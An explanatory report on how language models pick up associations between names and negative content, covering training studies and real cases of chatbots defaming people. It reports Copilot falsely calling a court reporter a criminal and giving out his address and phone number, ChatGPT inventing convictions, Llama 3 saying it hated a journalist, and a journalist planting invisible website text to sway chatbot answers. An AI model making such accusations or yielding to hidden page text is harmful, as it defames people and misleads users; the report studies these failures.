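Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested how the mix of true and false statements affects a model. They took Qwen models that had already been through pretraining, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and trained them further on text about 52 facts. Some of the text gave the right answer, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and the rest gave a wrong one, such as Marseille. When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half was false,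 and to more than 55% when at least nine tenths was. (The paper's abstract gives the last figure for everything from 50% upward, which its detailed results do not support.)

These percentages are not comparable with the doses used by Graf and colleagues, because the additional training text contained only the 52 facts. But they suggest that the proportion of favourable to unfavourable text about a subject matters, as the derivation for GloVe predicts. As training went on, a model's preference for the right answer also tended to stay steady for a while and then switch quickly. If reputations behave in the same way, a name's score might not fall gradually with each bad story. Facts are a rough guide to reputations, though, since a factual question has one right answer and most people's coverage is mixed.

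A more direct test of the claim could use invented people, like the three in the news story about the stabbing. Researchers would write a large set of stories in which Alan Marsh commits crimes against Peter Lowe and Helen Croft reports on them. A fourth person would appear equally often in neutral news. They would add the stories to the pretraining text and train several models, giving each name a different role in each model's stories so that the names themselves could not explain the results.

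Researchers would then put each name into harmless sentences and compare the sentiment scores. If being near negative words is enough to lower a name's score, the victim's and reporter's names should score about as badly as the criminal's. If models learn who did what, only the criminal's name should score badly. Repeating the test after fine-tuning would show whether either effect persists in the kind of model people use.

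### Labelled comments as a second source

Developers usually fine-tune a model on labelled examples before using it to score comments, and those examples may add their own associations. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tried to separate the effects of pre-training and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on nearly 130,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which people had labelled as toxic or harmless. They then measured how often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments containing each of 50 words for social groups, such as "gay" and "Muslim".

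They repeated this with a version of RoBERTa that had no pretraining and learned only from the labelled comments. They also removed all the comments containing the 50 words and fine-tuned both versions on the rest. The table shows how closely each model's pattern of errors across the 50 words matched that of the ordinary model, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| | All labelled comments | Comments containing the words removed |
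|---|---|---|
| With pretraining | 1 (the ordinary model) | 0.93 |
| Without pretraining | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The labelled comments and pretraining each produced much of the pattern on their own. Without pretraining, the correlation was still 0.64. When the labelled comments never mentioned the words, the pretrained model made almost the same pattern of errors as before. The pattern disappeared only when the model had neither pretraining nor labelled comments that mentioned the words. For example, Steed and colleagues' model classified a text containing only the word "gay" as toxic, which they suspect it had learned from insults on the web.

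When both sources were available, the labelled comments seemed to matter more. A 10% increase in the share of a word's mentions that were toxic was associated with a 6.3% increase in the rate of false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the pretrained model's negativity toward the word, which is fairly large, was associated with an increase of only 3.7%.

One weakness of the comparison is that the version without pretraining was much less accurate (67.4% against 94.3%), so some of its errors may have different causes from those of the ordinary model. Another is that the 50 words are not names. "Gay" is common both on the web and in labelled comments, but most people's names would not occur once in 130,000 comments. For those names, the fine-tuning data is like the version from which the team removed the 50 words, so any association most likely comes from pretraining. If a politician's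 name is common in abusive comments, the model could have learned an association at either stage.

Deleting the toxic comments that contained a word did little to correct the pretrained model's errors, which still had a correlation of 0.99 with the original pattern. Jigsaw added harmless sentences containing the affected words. This at least gives the model evidence against the association it learned in pretraining, whereas deletion gives it none.

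### Pretraining can also reduce sensitivity

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023) found in *Bias Beyond English* that sentiment models were fairer with pretraining than without it. We would expect the opposite if pretraining text were the main source of negative associations. They trained a simple model on Amazon reviews alone and fine-tuned a pretrained BERT model on the same reviews, for each of five languages (English, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese). Both kinds of model rated sentences from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive).

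The team put different words for people into otherwise identical sentences, such as "him" or "her" in "The conversation with him was irritating". The simple models had the larger biases in every language, for gender and, where the team tested it, for race or immigration. They also made more extreme errors. The simple German model often changed its rating from very positive to very negative when a sentence mentioned a minority, while the German BERT model's rating tended to change only from neutral to negative.

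Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had suggested before the experiment that pretraining might reduce biases caused by small samples. If a word for an immigrant group occurs in only three reviews, all negative, a model trained only on the review dataset has no other evidence about the word. A pretrained model has processed the word in thousands of other contexts, so the three reviews should affect it less. The same is probably true of some names.

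However, the simple models also differed from BERT in considering only which words a review contained, not their order, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from pretraining. People's names appeared only in the English sentences, which came from Kiritchenko and Mohammad's test, and in the Spanish test for immigration. The other tests used pronouns or words for groups. Biases against men were also common. The result is a good reason not to assume that pretraining always makes a model more biased, but it provides little evidence about the names of particular people.

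### Fine-tuning and the pattern across nationalities

Fine-tuning can also change how often an association affects the output without changing which names are worst affected. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, found this when they swapped names in short Wikipedia biographies and had models summarize the edited text. In one biography, they replaced the name of Antoine Richard, a French sprinter, with that of Naoki Tsukahara, a Japanese athlete. The text still described a former athlete from France who had won French championships, but BART, a pretrained model fine-tuned on news summaries, wrote that he was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother.

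The researchers counted how often a summary gave the nationality associated with the inserted name instead of the one stated in the text. BART did this in 27.1% of summaries with Asian names, 13.1% with European names, 3.7% with African names and 2.8% with names from the Americas. A second model, PEGASUS, copied much more of its wording from the original text and made fewer such errors, but its error rate was also highest for Asian names, at 4.6%.

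The team tested the models before fine-tuning by having them complete the sentence "[NAME] is a citizen of ...". BART chose the right country for 71.2% of Asian names but only 14.3% of names from the Americas. Summaries also tended to have more errors for countries whose names BART identified more reliably, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. So the association was present before the models learned to write summaries.

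Ladhak and colleagues then changed the fine-tuning. Training on two other collections of news summaries reduced the errors, as did adjusting only a small part of the model. Two methods of partial adjustment lowered BART's overall error rate from 12.9% to 6.7% and 4.6%, respectively. But they conclude that the distribution of errors across nationalities stayed essentially the same.

Asian names always had the most errors, followed by European names, but the sizes of the gaps changed. The error rate for Asian names was about twice the European rate after ordinary fine-tuning, 1.6 times as high with one of the partial methods, and 3.8 times as high with the other. Fine-tuning therefore affected how unequal the errors were as well as how many there were.

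The study traces the association to the pretrained model but not to particular text. The researchers suggest that pretraining text may describe Asian people in stereotyped ways, which resembles the claim about negative contexts. They also suggest two explanations that do not resemble it. Korean or Vietnamese names may point more clearly to one country because each language is closely tied to one, or the spelling of some names may be easier to recognise.

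Names from outside Wikipedia gave similar results, with error rates of 32% for Vietnamese names and 2% for French ones, so the models were not just recalling famous people. In more than a quarter of the summaries with Asian names, the models followed the name instead of the nationality stated in the biography. These errors show how strong an association can be, although nationality isn't negative in itself.

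Later work suggests that a different training method can weaken the association. *AdvSumm* (2025) proposes such a method for summarization and reports far fewer nationality errors for Asian names than with ordinary BART, though errors rose slightly for a few pairs of countries. Like the name penalties that Huang and colleagues used, this method can reduce an effect without showing where the effect came from.

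### When the text is unfamiliar

Fine-tuning may also suppress an association only on text that resembles the fine-tuning data. *To Labor is Not to Suffer* (Chen, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in social media posts that people had labelled as neutral. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the SemEval-2017 dataset misclassified 27.3% of the neutral posts in that dataset as positive or negative, compared with 57.2% of those in another dataset, GoEmotions.

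Most of the additional errors were neutral posts labelled as negative. The model made this error on 13.0% of the neutral posts in the familiar data and 43.2% in the other data, while the share it labelled positive hardly changed. A model fine-tuned on GoEmotions misclassified only 21.0% of the same kind of posts, so most of them could be classified correctly.

Chen and colleagues think that models learn associations between words and emotions in pretraining, and that these return when fine-tuning no longer helps. In their example, the chatbot model GPT-3.5, which was not fine-tuned for this task, labelled "I'm surprised that it will be Monday tomorrow" as negative, on the grounds that the writer was not looking forward to the working week. Across the models they tested, errors were more common in posts with more words from categories such as work, money and death.

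They warn that these correlations do not show that the words cause the errors. Their method may also make the correlations look stronger than they are. They grouped the posts by how many words of a category each contained, then gave every post its group's average error rate. This removes the differences between posts within a group, which would otherwise weaken the correlation.

Differences in labelling could also help explain the rise from 27.3% to 57.2%. In SemEval-2017, people chose between positive, negative and neutral, while in GoEmotions they looked for particular emotions and marked a post as neutral if it had none. Someone could consider a complaint about a late train unemotional but still negative. In that case, the model's measured error would partly come from the two datasets using "neutral" differently.

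The study tested categories of words, not names. But if the explanation is right, a name could appear harmless when developers test it on text like their fine-tuning data, then lower the scores of comments from another website. Developers could check this by swapping the same names into both kinds of text and comparing how much the scores differ between names in each. Unlike the count of misread posts, those differences would not depend on where each dataset's labellers drew the line between neutral and negative.

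## Real people described through the bad news around them

Helen Croft, the invented court reporter, has her name on hundreds of stories about crimes that other people committed. Martin Bernklau, a real reporter, was in a similar position after decades of covering trials in the German city of Tübingen for newspapers. In 2024 he typed his name and town into Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, to see how it presented his articles, and it described him as a criminal.

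### The court reporter

Copilot made false accusations against Martin Bernklau, a court reporter, that came from trials of other people he had reported on. One answer, quoted in heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, described a 54-year-old Martin Bernklau who had been accused of abusing children, had confessed in court and was "ashamed and remorseful". Other answers described him as an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and a swindler of widows. Copilot also gave out his real address and telephone number.

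After a Bavarian data protection official contacted Microsoft, the claims disappeared for about three days and then came back. Microsoft told The Register, a technology news site, that it had taken "appropriate and immediate action" and that it advises users to check the linked sources. Bernklau thought the company had later blocked his name entirely, according to The Register's *Microsoft Bing Copilot accuses reporter of crimes he covered* (2024). Prosecutors declined to bring charges because no human had written the accusations. *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported that Bernklau's attempt at legal action had initially failed.

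In Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer, argued that the training text must have included Bernklau's articles, so the words most likely to appear with Bernklau's name were about crimes. This is almost exactly the claim about negative contexts, but Thorne did not test it, and several details suggest that web pages played a large part.

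A guest on the German broadcast about the case explained that Copilot combines Bing search results with ChatGPT, according to a transcript published by the guest's video translation company, alugha. Bernklau also told the Register that he had entered the name and town of a criminal judge he knew. Copilot presented the judge as the offender in a sexual abuse case the judge had decided only a few weeks before. Developers usually need months to pretrain and release a model, so Copilot almost certainly found that case on the web. It could have found Bernklau's articles the same way, although many were old enough to be in the training text too.

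German newspapers often withhold a defendant's full name, which may help to explain both errors. A report might mention "a 54-year-old man" from a nearby district and give full names only for the judge and the reporter. A system using such a page to say who Martin Bernklau was could easily attach the description to the wrong person. In another answer, Copilot described him as a 37-year-old drug addict and hostage-taker, so it seems to have taken his age from whichever case it was describing. Confusing him with a defendant would be a mistake in reading one article, and it could happen even if the model had no prior association with his name.

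Nearness to negative words also makes it hard to explain what happened after the broadcast. The new coverage put Bernklau's name beside "child molester", yet Copilot's answer improved. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* reports that Copilot now described him as someone whom an AI system had falsely labelled. Microsoft may have written that answer by hand, since Thorne describes a prepared reply that cleared Bernklau, but Perplexity, another company's chatbot, gave a similar answer based on the same broadcast. Both systems could evidently get his role right when a page stated it plainly.

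Copilot's most shocking answer is weaker evidence than it first seems. When Bernklau asked whether he was really a convicted father, Copilot said he was and added that it was "unfortunate that someone with such a criminal past has a family". His question already mentioned the conviction, so Copilot may have been following his wording. The disapproving tone followed from the false claim that he was a criminal, and few readers would have found the remark strange if he had committed the crimes.

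### The whistleblower

Brian Hood's case is better evidence about training text. Hood was chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, when he discovered in 2005 that the company was bribing foreign officials. He reported it, and the Supreme Court of Victoria later commended his courage. By 2023 he was mayor of Hepburn Shire, and constituents were telling him that ChatGPT described him as one of the criminals.

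According to TL News' *Ground-breaking AI defamation case*, ChatGPT generated false claims that he had been accused of bribing officials in Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam, had pleaded guilty to two counts of false accounting, and had been sentenced to 30 months in prison. He had never been charged with anything.

In The Courier's *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*, Hood recalled that some paragraphs of ChatGPT's answers were "absolutely correct", with the right names, dates and places, but that the next would say he had gone to jail. The ordinary version of ChatGPT could not search the web in March 2023, when his lawyers wrote to its maker, OpenAI, so the correct details must have come from training or from users' questions. The real case also involved criminal charges and guilty pleas, so the model may have given Hood someone else's role.

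One would expect this confusion from a model that had learned which words and names go together but not who did what. By contrast, Giovanni Falcone and Alexei Navalny scored well in Elbouanani and colleagues' tests of politicians' names, despite the violence in text about them. This may be because both are far more famous than Hood, which gives a model many more chances to learn their roles. That explanation is a guess, since we can't tell from a sentiment score what a model has learned about someone's life.

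The question may also have contributed to the false statements, which appeared when people asked about Hood's role in the bribery scandal. That question already ties his name to a crime, and a sentence about someone's involvement in bribery more often continues with a conviction than with an act of courage. A model could have added the guilty plea and the prison term because they are typical of such cases, even if it had no negative association with "Brian Hood". Asking "Who is Brian Hood?" would have been a fairer test of the name.

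Hood told the Courier that OpenAI at first ignored the lawyers' letter, then replied that a notice on its website warned users about errors. OpenAI later corrected the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error message when users asked about his past. Wilding (2024) also noted that the version based on GPT-4 no longer produced the claim. The stronger model may have distinguished the roles better, or OpenAI may have handled Hood's name as a special case.

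The dispute ended without a court ruling, but reports differ on how. Panichi (2024), in *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case*, reported a settlement and said Hood's lawyer had confirmed that OpenAI agreed to remove the false content. Hood said that he dropped the matter because a trial would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, and that the corrections had reduced the damages he could expect.

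### The columnist

Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, complained about the tone chatbots took toward him. In 2023 he published a strange conversation with Bing's chatbot, which called itself Sydney. For months afterwards, readers sent him screenshots in which other chatbots seemed hostile to him. In 2024 a version of Meta's Llama 3 answered a user's question about him with several bitter paragraphs, ending "I hate Kevin Roose." Roose described this in his own article, which Longreads excerpted.

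A model's statement that it hates someone is closer to what the 2019 paper proposed than the false claim about Hood's prison sentence was, because the name alone seems to have brought out the negativity. Llama 3 had no connection with Microsoft, and Meta released it more than a year after the Sydney article. If the hostility did carry over from Sydney to Llama 3, it most likely did so through public text.

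The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled* summarizes Roose's theory that models trained on the coverage learned to link his name with the demise of a well-known chatbot. But that coverage may have included angry posts about Roose from people who had liked Sydney. A model that learned from those posts would be repeating a judgement of him, whereas Bernklau's and Hood's names appeared beside terrible events that nobody blamed them for.

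The user asked, "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?" This invites a dramatic answer because it asks a chatbot about its feelings and, with "these days", suggests that they have changed. The answer might have been just as bitter about another journalist who had criticized chatbots. Anyone can download Llama 3, unlike the 2023 version of ChatGPT, so researchers can still ask it the same question hundreds of times with other columnists' names. Until someone does, a single rant is weak evidence of a lasting association.

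There was no false fact for Meta to correct, and Roose tried to improve his reputation himself. On experts' advice, he put favourable information about himself on websites, some of it in text invisible to human visitors. The chatbots he tested became less critical of him. The change suggests that their answers depended partly on pages they could fetch, since adding text to a website does not alter a model that has already finished training. It doesn't show where the earlier criticism came from, because a flattering page could offset either a negative association from pretraining or an unflattering page.

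### False accusations with other causes

Chatbots have also falsely accused people with no such history in the news, so a false accusation alone is not evidence of negative contexts in the training text. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a man in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had killed two of his children, according to GovTech's *Did AI falsely accuse a man in Norway of a crime?* His question did not mention crime.

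In another case, a journalist used ChatGPT to research a real lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT wrote that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Cleary Gottlieb's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over ChatGPT Output* (2025) points out that Walters had never been a party to the case.

Walters sued, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) considers the result hard to dispute under American law. The only person who received the statement knew that ChatGPT made mistakes and had concluded that the statement was false, and Walters could not show damages.

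Thorne, whose article wrongly says that Walters won, suggests that the training text linked Walters with the foundation because both campaign for gun rights. That may be true, but one could find a similar explanation for almost any error. Sharing a subject with the foundation also would not by itself lead a model to score Walters's name as negative.

Confusing people with similar names can cause the same harm. Bing's AI summary about one Jeffery Battle included a prison sentence for seditious conspiracy that a different man, Jeffrey Leon Battle, had received. This resembles grounding, in which a model applies associations with a famous Donald to an ordinary one, but here the system was summarizing web pages. A judge sent the case to private arbitration in October 2024, and the law firm BCLP's *AI and Your Business* says the public may never learn how it ended.

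A system that searches the web can still make an accusation that appears on none of the pages it found. In May 2026 a Munich court issued an injunction against Google, whose AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely tied two publishers to scams and subscription traps. According to *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026), the court found that the summaries had confused the publishers with other companies and drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. It held Google directly responsible because it considered the summaries Google's own content. Likewise, a list of the pages Copilot fetched would not settle how it came to link Bernklau's name to the crimes.

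### Why the cases cannot give a rate

Bernklau's story alone can't show whether covering trials makes a chatbot more likely to call a reporter a criminal, because correct descriptions of court reporters don't make the news. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone asks a chatbot about 1,000 court reporters and 1,000 sports reporters. If it describes 20 of the court reporters and 2 of the sports reporters as criminals, the risk is ten times as high for court reporters. If it describes 20 of each as criminals, covering trials makes no difference. Bernklau's story could have appeared in either case, and it would probably have drawn more attention than a sports reporter's because his work covering trials seems to explain the mistake.

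The judge is a second example from the same town, but Bernklau chose the name himself, and there is no record of how many others he tried. When The Register's reporter asked Copilot about himself, it gave a passable summary followed by a list of articles he had never written. The same query later returned links to real ones, so a single answer is a poor guide to how a system treats even one person.

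Nobody can now collect the missing answers. Bernklau told the Register that Copilot's output about him had been changing daily, even hourly, for three months. Microsoft then appeared to block his name, OpenAI made the old ChatGPT return an error for Hood, and news coverage of both men gave later systems plain statements of what had happened. A correct answer today could result from any of these changes.

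Companies may still hold records of what their systems fetched and produced, and lawsuits could make some of them public. In July 2026 an American judge refused to dismiss the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports. To measure how often these errors occur, researchers would have to ask a current system the same question about many reporters, several times each, with web search on and then off. Errors that remained without web search could not come from pages fetched at the time, and a higher rate of them among court reporters would point to what the model had learned in training.
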